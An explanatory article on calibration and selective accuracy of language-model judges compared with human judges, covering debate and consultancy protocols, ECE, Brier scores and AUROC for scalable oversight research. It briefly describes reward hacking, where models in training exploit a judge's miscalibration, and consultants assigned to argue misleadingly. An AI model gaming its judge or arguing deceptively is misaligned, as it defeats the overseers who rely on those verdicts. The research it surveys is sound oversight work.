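# Overconfidence of language-model judges: calibration and selective accuracy compared with human judges

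## What is an overconfident judge, and why does it matter?

A model judge is a language model that decides which of two answers or arguments is right, or whether a single answer is acceptable. It can also give a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its verdict being correct. A judge is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is lower.

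Suppose a judge reads two opposing arguments, picks answer A and reports 98% confidence. Because A is either right or wrong, we can check that number only across many verdicts. If the judge is calibrated, its confidence matches its accuracy, so 98 of every 100 verdicts it gives at 98% should be correct. If only 80 are correct, the judge is overconfident. Someone relying on it expects 2 errors and gets 20, with no way to tell which verdicts are wrong, because all of them have the same 98% confidence.

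A gap of that size changes what a user should do. Suppose an undetected error costs twenty times as much as having a person check the verdict. If the 98% is accurate, leaving a verdict unchecked costs on average 0.4 times as much as checking it, so checking wastes money. If the true figure is 80%, leaving it unchecked costs on average four times as much as checking it, so a person should check every one of these verdicts, but a user who believes the 98% will check none of them.

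### What model judges are for

A judge can grade a proposed answer to a question as correct or incorrect, or rank items by comparing them two at a time. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) ranks AI systems by having a model judge compare their outputs on the same task, then using a statistical model to turn the wins into a ranking. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) covers a tournament of economics papers in which a small Google model reads two papers in full, picks the better one and labels its confidence high, medium or low.

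Judges also supply training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. A program can often check a sum or a piece of code, but not an essay. For tasks that are hard to verify, the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gave up conventional reward models and has the model being trained judge its own answers, guided by written rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among other systems whose developers appear to build similar criteria into their training or data. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 give no information about whether the judges' scores are calibrated.

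A judge's most demanding job is to oversee a model stronger than itself. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of giving accurate feedback on work that the supervisor could not have done. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on the verdicts of a smaller, weaker one. They regard using each generation of models to judge the next as a natural course for AI development. A weak judge will sometimes be unable to assess the work reliably, and trustworthy confidence estimates would show when this happens.

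### What people do with the confidence

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) observes that without usable confidence scores, a team must either trust every verdict or review them all by hand, which defeats the purpose of automation. With usable scores, the team can set a threshold and send only the cases below it to people. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) accepts confident verdicts and passes the others to a stronger model. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge with low confidence searches the web, and if its confidence stays low, it abstains and flags the case for human review. Overconfidence undermines all these arrangements because a wrong verdict given with 98% confidence clears the threshold and gets no further review.

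Confidence can also weight votes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) pooled several judges by adding up the probabilities they gave each answer. Suppose one judge favours A at 98% and two favour B at 70%. A collects 98 + 30 + 30 = 158 points and B collects 2 + 70 + 70 = 142, so one very sure judge outvotes two moderately sure ones. If that judge had reported 80%, B would have won by 160 to 140. Disagreement within a panel can also be informative, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) feeds the spread between judges into training.

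Finally, the judge's confidence can be used as the reward. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a speech's reward was proportional to the judge's confidence that it defended the correct side. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes gave 0.75. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a judge's probability directly, and they require that about 80% of the answers rewarded with 0.8 be correct. If that holds, the average reward equals what an answer key would give. But suppose one style of answer is right 80% of the time and the judge gives it 0.98, while another is right 90% of the time and gets 0.9. Training then favours the less accurate style. Models in training tend to exploit such errors in a judge, which is called reward hacking.

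### Debate and consultancy: one question, two protocols

Two protocols, debate and consultancy, let researchers compare human and model judges on the same material. In one example from the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the judge must decide who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters of a science-fiction story the judge has not read. Answer A, the correct one, is that she is Eddie's neighbour and joins him on a prospecting hike, where they have lunch but find no radioactivity. Answer B is that Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

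In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Here the experts were language models that had the whole story. Each wrote an opening argument without seeing the other's, then replied to its opponent over two more rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The expert for A quoted lines about searching for uranium and eating sandwiches. The expert for B quoted a long explanation of isotopes, which Eddie does give in the story. The expert for A then pointed out that Eddie gives it over dinner, after the hike, when Teena's mother asks him to. The human judge chose A with 85% confidence.

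That exchange shows the reasoning behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. If refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, an expert facing an opponent does best by arguing for the truth.

In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer without an opponent and replies to questions, and the judge then decides whether to accept the answer. If a consultant were assigned to B on the same question, the isotope quotation would appear again, correctly marked as verified, and nobody would have a reason to mention dinner. The judge could ask where the conversation takes place, but the consultant could respond with another genuine quotation and leave the setting vague, so everything the judge reads might be accurate even if the answer is wrong.

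Something similar happened in a consultancy about a man called Haron Gorka, whom nobody in town had heard of. The consultant argued that he was a visitor using a false name. The judge asked whether he might have come from another star, but the consultant never quoted the story's line about a home near Canopus, which would have answered the question.

This arrangement is also common outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

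### Why the text is hidden and the consultant is wrong half of the time

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. To study how people might supervise future systems that know more than they do, the experimenters created a gap in knowledge by withholding a text from the judge. Experiments of this kind are called hidden-text, or information-asymmetric, experiments. The texts are fictional stories, so general knowledge is almost no help. This matters because a judge who already knows the subject can ignore the arguments, and the verdict is then weak evidence about the protocol. The experimenters also need to know the right answer to score the judge. Both teams therefore chose questions that readers with unlimited time had answered correctly and that most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong.

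Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call hiding text from the judge an artificial limit, since future AI systems will probably outdo people in reasoning and skill as well as in access to information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, show the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. Their judge has to check an argument, whereas a judge in a hidden-text experiment has to allow for evidence it may never see. A judge that is well calibrated at one of these tasks may not be well calibrated at the other.

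The consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, which keeps consultancy comparable to debate. In a debate each answer has an advocate, so the fact that somebody defends an answer is no evidence that it is correct. If the consultant were usually right, a judge could score well by agreeing every time. With an even split, a judge who always agrees is right in 50% of cases, and if that judge reports 95% confidence, it is overconfident by 45 percentage points.

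The other reason is that Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones teach the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. In consultancy this danger is explicit, because the expert is told to mislead in half of the sessions.

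Critics think this makes consultancy too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues concede that it is probably a weak baseline for that reason, and they add an open version in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues likewise let the expert argue for its own solution. This choice affects calibration as well as accuracy, because calibration depends on the mix of cases. A judge who gives consultants a 90% chance of being right is badly overconfident if half of them are wrong, but well calibrated if 90% of them are right.

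### Static and interactive protocols

In a static protocol the final judge only reads a finished transcript. In an interactive one the judge sends messages while the transcript is being made, and so can press a debater on a weak point or ask for a missing quotation. A static consultancy still needs somebody to question the consultant, and Khan and colleagues gave that job to GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. Their trials with human judges had four arrangements:

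| Protocol | Who sends messages during the session | Who gives the final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | nobody | a person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | a person |
| Interactive debate | a person | a person |
| Interactive consultancy | a person | a person |

Experimenters can also give the transcript of an interactive session to another judge, human or model, who took no part in it. That judge reads questions someone else chose, and may pick up hints of what the questioner believed.

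### Inaccurate, biased or miscalibrated

Overconfidence is a form of miscalibration, which is distinct from low accuracy and from bias. A judge that decides 60% of hard cases correctly and reports 60% confidence is not very accurate, but users can rely on its stated confidence. A judge that is right 95% of the time but reports 99.9% confidence is overconfident, even though it is far more accurate, because it makes fifty times as many errors as its stated confidence implies.

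Bias is a systematic preference for something irrelevant to the merits. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) gives two standard examples: position bias, a preference for whichever item comes first (or second) in the prompt, and verbosity bias, a preference for longer items. A biased judge can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if it always picks the first answer and reports 50% confidence on every verdict in a test where the right answer comes first half of the time.

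Overconfidence also needs a different remedy from position bias and verbosity bias. Researchers deal with position bias by running each comparison in both orders, and with verbosity bias by limiting the length of the arguments, but neither step ensures that verdicts given with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. A judge can also be both overconfident and position-biased. If it picks the first answer with 98% confidence, and does so again after the experimenter swaps the answers, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so its accuracy on that pair is 50%.

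### Why compare models with people

We compare model judges with human judges because the models do work that people used to do or would otherwise do. Oversight researchers often make this substitution deliberately. Kenton and colleagues, for example, use language models as stand-ins for human judges. Comparing the two on the same transcripts also helps identify the cause of overconfidence. If both place too much confidence in a wrong answer, the arguments may have been misleading, but if only the models do, the problem more likely lies in how they evaluate the arguments or express uncertainty.

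Human judges are an imperfect standard. They bring their own opinions, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' beliefs before and after a debate. They can also be overconfident, as some of the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) were about Covid-19. The people in these studies are also seldom typical. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a test phase, selecting them for agreement with one another and for the quality of their explanations. Michael and colleagues drew their judges largely from the New York University debate team and ranked them by a score that rewarded honest probabilities. A hurried annotator without such practice might do considerably worse.

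## How are calibration and selective-accuracy curves drawn and read?

To compare a human judge with a model judge, an experimenter records each judge's verdicts, the judge's confidence in each one, and whether it was right, then draws two curves from each judge's record. A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots how often the judge is right at each level of confidence. A selective-accuracy curve plots the judge's accuracy on the verdicts that remain after the least confident ones are removed.

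### Drawing the calibration curve

The confidence to record is the judge's confidence in the answer it chose. With two possible answers, a judge that gives A a probability of 30% has chosen B with 70% confidence, so the recorded confidence always falls between 50% and 100%. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger of the two probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens A and B. Elasky and colleagues instead prompt their judge to call each debater correct or incorrect and give a confidence between 0.50 and 1.00.

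Not every rating scale can be folded this way. Participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* chose one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 100. Someone who picks the first statement and enters 30 probably does not mean that the second is more likely to be right. An analyst can still plot such ratings, but reading 80 as a claim to be right 80% of the time is an assumption, because nobody asked the participants for a probability.

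The next step is to group the verdicts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite test can check calibration at every confidence level, so researchers divide the confidence scale into bins of equal width and compute the mean confidence and accuracy within each bin. They plot each bin as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated judge's points lie on or near the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

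This example uses two invented judges, M, which is overconfident, and H, which is cautious. Each has given 100 verdicts at three levels of confidence. The last column gives the 95% Wilson interval for accuracy.

| Judge | Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 98% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 68–88% |
| M | 85% | 25 | 17 | 68% | 48–83% |
| M | 60% | 15 | 9 | 60% | 36–80% |
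| H | 90% | 40 | 38 | 95% | 83–99% |
| H | 75% | 35 | 31 | 89% | 74–95% |
| H | 60% | 25 | 18 | 72% | 52–86% |

M's curve meets the diagonal at 60%, then falls to 17 points below it at 85% and 18 points below at 98%. The interval for the top group ends at 88%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap there. The point at 60% is based on only 15 verdicts, so although it lies on the diagonal, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 80%.

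H's three points all lie above the diagonal, but each interval includes the confidence H reported, so no single point establishes underconfidence. Together they are stronger evidence, because H's confidence levels imply 77.25 correct verdicts and H got 87. A calibrated judge would show a gap this large in only about 2% of tests.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, describe two ways to draw this uncertainty. Confidence bands surround the observed curve and show where the true curve may lie. Consistency bands surround the diagonal and show how far from it a calibrated judge's points would fall by chance, so a point outside the band is evidence of miscalibration.

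Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. M's point at 60% is the same size as its point at 98%, which represents four times as many verdicts. Radharapu and colleagues therefore print each bin's share of the verdicts on its bar.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The usual one-number summary of the curve is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For each bin, take the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weight it by the bin's share of all verdicts, and add up:

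ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

For M, ECE is 0.60 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.17 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.1505. For H, it is 0.0975. Because ECE uses absolute differences, these figures don't show that M is overconfident and H is underconfident. The curve shows this, as do the averages. M has a mean confidence of 89.05% and an accuracy of 74%, while H has 77.25% and 87%. Papers also report ECE in different units. Tian and colleagues use percentage points, so their 39.25 corresponds to 0.3925 in the tables of Radharapu and colleagues.

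The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. When M reports 98% confidence, the squared difference is 0.0004 if the verdict is correct and 0.9604 if it is wrong. M's Brier score is 0.213 and H's is 0.116. A judge that always reported 50% would score 0.25.

A standard decomposition, which goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, splits the score into three parts:

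Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term is like ECE but with squared gaps, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far each confidence group's accuracy is from the judge's overall accuracy. It is high when the judge's confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones, so it is subtracted from the total. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. Calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.027 − 0.006 + 0.192 = 0.213 for M and 0.011 − 0.008 + 0.113 = 0.116 for H.

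The uncertainty term differs between judges because the outcome is whether the judge's own verdict was correct, so a more accurate judge has a smaller term. In weather forecasting, the term is the same for every forecaster, since it depends only on how often it rains. M's Brier score is 0.097 worse than H's, but 0.079 of that comes from the uncertainty term and only 0.016 from calibration. Using the Brier score to compare the judges' overconfidence would therefore mostly compare their accuracy. Tian and colleagues list this mixing of calibration with other qualities among the score's weaknesses.

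### AUROC and selective accuracy

AUROC uses only the order of the confidences and ignores their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. M has 74 correct and 26 wrong verdicts, which make 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs. The correct verdict has the higher confidence in 774 pairs and the same confidence in 766, so M's AUROC is (774 + 383) ÷ 1,924 = 0.60, not much better than the 0.50 expected by chance. H's AUROC is 0.71.

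A selective-accuracy curve plots the accuracy of the verdicts above a confidence threshold against coverage, the share of verdicts kept. Lowering the threshold adds verdicts in order from most to least confident. Keeping only M's most confident group gives 80% accuracy at 60% coverage, adding the next group gives 76.5% at 85% coverage, and keeping everything gives 74%. H's accuracy falls from 95% at 40% coverage to 92% at 75% and 87% at full coverage. Some papers plot the error rate instead and call the result a risk–coverage curve.

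A useful selective-accuracy curve slopes downwards as coverage grows, because the verdicts added last are the least accurate. If the curve is flat, discarding unsure verdicts doesn't improve accuracy. M's curve is close to flat, since discarding 40% of its verdicts raises accuracy by only six points.

Two judges should be compared at equal coverage rather than at an equal threshold. A threshold of 90% keeps 60 of M's verdicts and 40 of H's, and this stricter selection could explain part of H's higher accuracy. If H also keeps 60 verdicts, by adding 20 drawn at random from its middle group, its accuracy is still about 93%, compared with 80% for M.

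*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* applied this procedure to people who had read a debate. With no threshold, 61.3% of their verdicts were correct. Keeping only verdicts rated 75 or more raised accuracy to 74.0%, and a threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0% while coverage fell to 27.6%. The ratings were useful for filtering, but if we read them as probabilities, people who gave at least 85 were overconfident by at least ten points.

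### Why a judge can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose someone replaces M's confidence levels with the accuracies in the table and changes nothing else, so that 98 becomes 80, 85 becomes 68 and 60 stays at 60.

| Measure | M as reported | M after the mapping | H as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% | 87% |
| Mean confidence | 89.05% | 74% | 77.25% |
| ECE | 0.1505 | 0 | 0.0975 |
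| Brier score | 0.213 | 0.186 | 0.116 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Selective accuracy, most confident group | 80% | 80% | 95% |

M now has perfect calibration on these verdicts, but its selective-accuracy curve has not changed. The mapping keeps the three groups in the same order, so raising the threshold still removes the same verdicts first. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove more generally that, after any correction that preserves order, a threshold can make only selections that it could already make before, and that AUROC stays the same apart from ties.

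The calibration curve therefore tests whether the number is true, and the selective-accuracy curve tests whether it ranks verdicts well. A user with a fixed requirement needs the first. If the rule is to accept verdicts at 90% or more, it passes 60 of M's verdicts before the mapping and none after it, which is the right result, since M has no group of verdicts that is 90% reliable. A user who can afford to check the worst 40 verdicts in every hundred needs only the ranking. (M's ECE falls to exactly zero because the mapping was fitted to the verdicts it corrects. A real correction needs separate data.)

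Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, found an example of this among AI agents. A Google model, Gemma 4 31B, reported its chance of success at each step of 201 tasks, mostly at values near 90%, 95% and 100%. They rescaled these forecasts and computed a log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A 98% forecast of success scores about −0.02 if the task succeeds and −3.9 if it fails. The rescaling moved AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the average log score by 5.67. The rescaled forecasts still scored only 0.008 better than reporting the average success rate every time. They were better calibrated than the originals but contained almost no information about which tasks would fail.

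Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a numerical example of the limiting case, a calibrated forecaster who always reports 50%. In their example, an event happens in 90% of the cases of one kind and 10% of the cases of another, equally common kind. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, while a forecaster who could tell the two kinds apart would score 0.09.

### Choosing the bins

M and H each use three confidence levels, so there is no need to choose bins. Real confidence scores are often continuous, and the choice of bins can then determine what the curve looks like. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three very different diagrams.

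Wide bins can also hide errors. For example, a judge might give 50 verdicts at 96% confidence, 43 of them correct, and 50 at 92%, all correct. It is overconfident by ten percentage points in the first group and underconfident by eight in the second, so its ECE is 0.09 when each group has its own bin. If one bin covers 90% to 100%, mean confidence is 94%, accuracy is 93% and ECE falls to 0.01. Binning also affects the Brier decomposition. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the decomposition then describes a judge whose confidence in each verdict has been replaced by the bin's average, and the parts need not add up to the original Brier score.

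Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to choose the bins from the data. The method starts with each confidence value as its own group. It merges any group that has lower accuracy than the group just below it in confidence, repeating until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. For example, if a judge is right in 14 of 20 verdicts at 70% confidence but only 12 of 20 at 80%, the two groups become one with 26 of 40 correct. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses the same construction with consistency bands. The method assumes that higher confidence never means lower accuracy, so if a judge really was less accurate at 100% than at 95%, the curve would be flat there instead of showing the drop.

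Models that write out their confidence pose the opposite problem because they use few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) had six models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, leaving most equal-width bins sparse or empty. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reported 95, its most common value, it was right 85% of the time.

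*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids sparse bins by giving every bin the same number of predictions. That helps with continuous scores, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of Dai and Wang's questions, and ten equal-count bins would split those identical ratings arbitrarily. Plotting each common value as its own point is simpler. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) does this only for a confidence of exactly 1, which gets its own bin in addition to ten ordinary ones.

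Another option is to do without bins. Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic, which they consider more stable than ECE. Sort the verdicts by confidence, keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, and take the distance between the highest and lowest totals, divided by the number of verdicts. For M the total stands at 0 after the verdicts at 60%, −4.25 after those at 85% and −15.05 at the end, which gives 0.1505. This equals the ECE because none of M's groups is underconfident. (Their version also gives more weight to confident verdicts.)

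### Too few verdicts, or the same ones repeated

A perfectly calibrated judge almost never gets an ECE of zero. Chance pushes some bins above the diagonal and others below, and ECE counts both as error because it uses the absolute value of each gap. If H had been perfectly calibrated at its three confidence levels, its expected ECE over 100 verdicts would still have been about 0.055, more than half of the 0.0975 it actually scored.

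Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, using 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins each time. The measured ECE was consistently well above zero. They found that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, that bins with equal numbers of predictions reduce it, and that the best number of bins grows with sample size. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated samples of 50 to 500 items from a set of 771 and found that ECE varied far more between small samples than between large ones. An ECE of 0.05 from 50 verdicts is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, and a ranking of judges by such figures could easily change with another 50 verdicts.

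The number of verdicts can also overstate the amount of evidence. Experimenters often show a model the same question several times, with the answers swapped or the debate rerun. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analysed more than 75,000 model verdicts on 100 subtopics. Suppose M's 100 verdicts came from 25 questions, each judged four times with the same result. They would provide only as much information as 25 verdicts, and the interval for M's top group would widen from 68–88% to 55–93%. The bands of Dimitriadis and colleagues also assume that cases are independent, or at least interchangeable.

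The remedy is to treat the question, not the verdict, as the unit. One can resample whole questions when computing confidence intervals, or use a test that works on clusters. The same study used chat rooms as the clusters for people who had discussed a debate together. It computed the net change in correct answers for each room, then randomly flipped the signs of those changes to see how large a total could arise by chance. For panels of models, it used subtopics as the clusters.

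### Easy tests and opposite errors

A judge that always reports 98% confidence has an ECE of 0.01 on a test where it is right 97% of the time and 0.28 on one where it is right 70% of the time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) cautions that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. Radharapu and colleagues found this pattern in a small judge based on Meta's Llama 8B. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench, a fairly easy set of comparisons, and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. Reports of a low ECE should therefore include the judge's accuracy and, preferably, a result from a harder test.

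Averages over different groups of judges or cases can mislead in much the same way. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call it global balance when mean confidence equals overall accuracy, and they stress that this is a weaker condition than calibration. In one arm of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people read a debate and then judged a related claim that it had not covered. Their mean confidence of 57.1 nearly matched their accuracy of 58.4%, but these averages combined two opposite gaps. Those who had started with a correct view of the general topic averaged 64.0 in confidence and 70.7% in accuracy, so they were underconfident by almost seven points. Those who had started with a false view averaged 51.0 and 47.9%, so they were overconfident by about three. With 41 and 48 people in the groups, chance could explain either gap, so the example only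 illustrates how opposite errors can cancel. They can also cancel within a single bin. If a judge in a consultancy accepts and rejects the answer equally often, and is right in 60% of the cases where it accepts and 90% of those where it rejects, a constant confidence of 75% would look calibrated.

### A score that rewards exaggeration

Some measures of oversight take in the judge's confidence without checking it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that accuracy is the wrong way to compare protocols such as debate and consultancy. Current models mostly choose to argue for the truth, so a judge who always agreed would score well without providing any oversight. They propose to measure how much better an expert does by arguing for the truth, and call this the agent score difference:

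agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false).

p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer after an expert has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after an expert has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate sessions. But in a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, the same transcript contains arguments for both answers, so p_false is 1 − p_true.

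In that kind of debate, a correct verdict at 80% confidence scores ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 and a wrong one scores −1.39. At 98%, the scores are 3.89 and −3.89. M's top group has 48 correct verdicts and 12 wrong ones, so it averages 2.34 at the reported 98%. If M had reported the accurate figure of 80%, the same verdicts would have averaged 0.83.

The effect can reverse a comparison. Over all 100 verdicts, M averages 1.57 and H averages 1.13, although H is right 87% of the time and M 74%. If both judges reported their true accuracy at each level, M would average 0.58 and H 1.72.

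The score in such a debate subtracts a second logarithm, which removes the penalty for exaggeration. If a judge is right with probability q and reports p, its expected score is (2q − 1) × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). For any judge that is right more than half of the time, this keeps rising as p approaches 1. The ordinary log score and the Brier score don't have this flaw, because both have their best expected value when p equals q.

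A verdict given with 100% confidence makes the agent score difference infinite, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend a version based on Brier scores. It simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false) and cannot exceed 2. On this version H scores slightly higher than M, 0.89 to 0.83, but exaggerating confidence still raises the score. If both stated their confidence accurately, H would score 1.16 and M 0.51.

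The agent score difference correctly describes the reward an expert would receive from a given judge, since an overconfident judge gives a larger reward for a win. It is less reliable as evidence that one protocol helps a judge find the truth better than another. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured the Brier version at about 1.4 for debate and 0.3 for consultancy, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judging 100 school mathematics problems. Part of this gap could exist because the judge was more overconfident after debates, and only a calibration curve for each protocol would show whether it was.

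## Where does a judge's confidence number come from?

Calibration curves and selective-accuracy curves take each verdict's confidence as given, but one model can produce quite different figures depending on how the experimenter obtains them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A finding that a judge is overconfident therefore applies only to the method that produced the numbers. Five methods are common:

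| Method | What the number measures | What it needs | Calls per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | how strongly the model favours one verdict token over the other | log probabilities of the output tokens | 1 |
| Stated number | the figure the model writes when asked | text output only | 1 |
| Repeated samples | how often one model repeats its verdict | text output, with some randomness | several |
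| Vote margin of a panel | the winning answer's lead among judges that differ in model, prompt or answer order | text output from each judge | 1 per vote |
| Simulated annotators | average token probability over prompts that imitate different people | log probabilities and human-labelled examples | 5 in the original version |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every possible token. If the prompt demands a one-letter verdict, the probabilities of A and B at that position can serve as the confidence. Khan and colleagues took the logarithms of these probabilities from GPT-4-Turbo and passed them through a softmax, which converts them into two probabilities that add up to 1:

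confidence in A = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the log probabilities of the two letters. In one of their published examples, a is −0.0476. Suppose b is −3.2. Then e^a is 0.9535, e^b is 0.0408, and confidence in A is 0.9535 ÷ 0.9943, or 95.9%. The remaining 0.6% of the probability, which belongs to other tokens, drops out.

Several tokens can express the same verdict, such as "Yes" and "YES", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens for each verdict before dividing. Commercial services may return only the most likely tokens, 20 in that study and 5 in Khan and colleagues' work. When one of the two answer letters was missing from the five, Khan and colleagues set its log probability to −100, which in a softmax amounts to complete certainty in the other letter.

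Token probabilities require no computation beyond the verdict itself, but many commercial models do not expose them, as Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) note in *VERDI*. They can also be worse than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. For three Qwen3.5 judges, *VERDI* reports AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones.

### After the model has written its reasoning

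The probability of the verdict token is informative only if the preceding text has not already determined the verdict. Many judges write out their reasoning first, and the verdict token then repeats the conclusion.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured the probability of a judge's verdict when the judge checks claims against evidence. The judge must answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient, using a structured format that puts the reasoning before the verdict. Over 279 verdicts from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the probability of the chosen verdict had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In 57 cases the benchmark's label was "conflicting" but the judge said the evidence supported or refuted the claim, and "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens in any of these cases. A probability near 1 here shows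 that the verdict follows from the written reasoning, but not how close the decision was or whether the model considered the alternative. Qi and colleagues likewise report values above 0.999 when judges answer in a structured format.

Khan and colleagues extracted confidence by asking the judge for a single letter without reasoning. This method avoids this problem, but it measures the confidence of a judge that couldn't deliberate. It also doesn't guarantee a usable spread of probabilities. When Xu tried a one-letter format, the most likely tokens after the chosen letter were punctuation marks. The other verdict letters had log probabilities of −24 to −30, so a softmax over the letters would have given the chosen one almost exactly 100%.

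The service that ran Xu's main experiment did not supply log probabilities for gpt-oss-120b, so Xu used another host. There, the same model and prompt gave a different verdict in 62 of the 279 cases.

### Judging twice with the answers exchanged

Position bias can inflate a token probability. The order-swap check separates this bias from a preference for the answer itself. The judge evaluates the transcript twice, with the answers and their arguments swapped the second time, and the experimenter averages the two probabilities for each answer. If an answer gets 98% as A and 96% as B, the average is 97%. If it gets 98% as A but only 4% as B, the average is 51%, which shows that the judge has almost no preference between the answers.

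Checking both orders doubles the number of calls, and it cannot detect a judge that gives 98% to the same wrong answer each time. The transcript must also make sense after the swap. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, the debaters never mentioned their letter, so a program could swap their speeches. In the interactive debates, people often addressed a debater by name or letter, so the team had to run a separate debate for each order.

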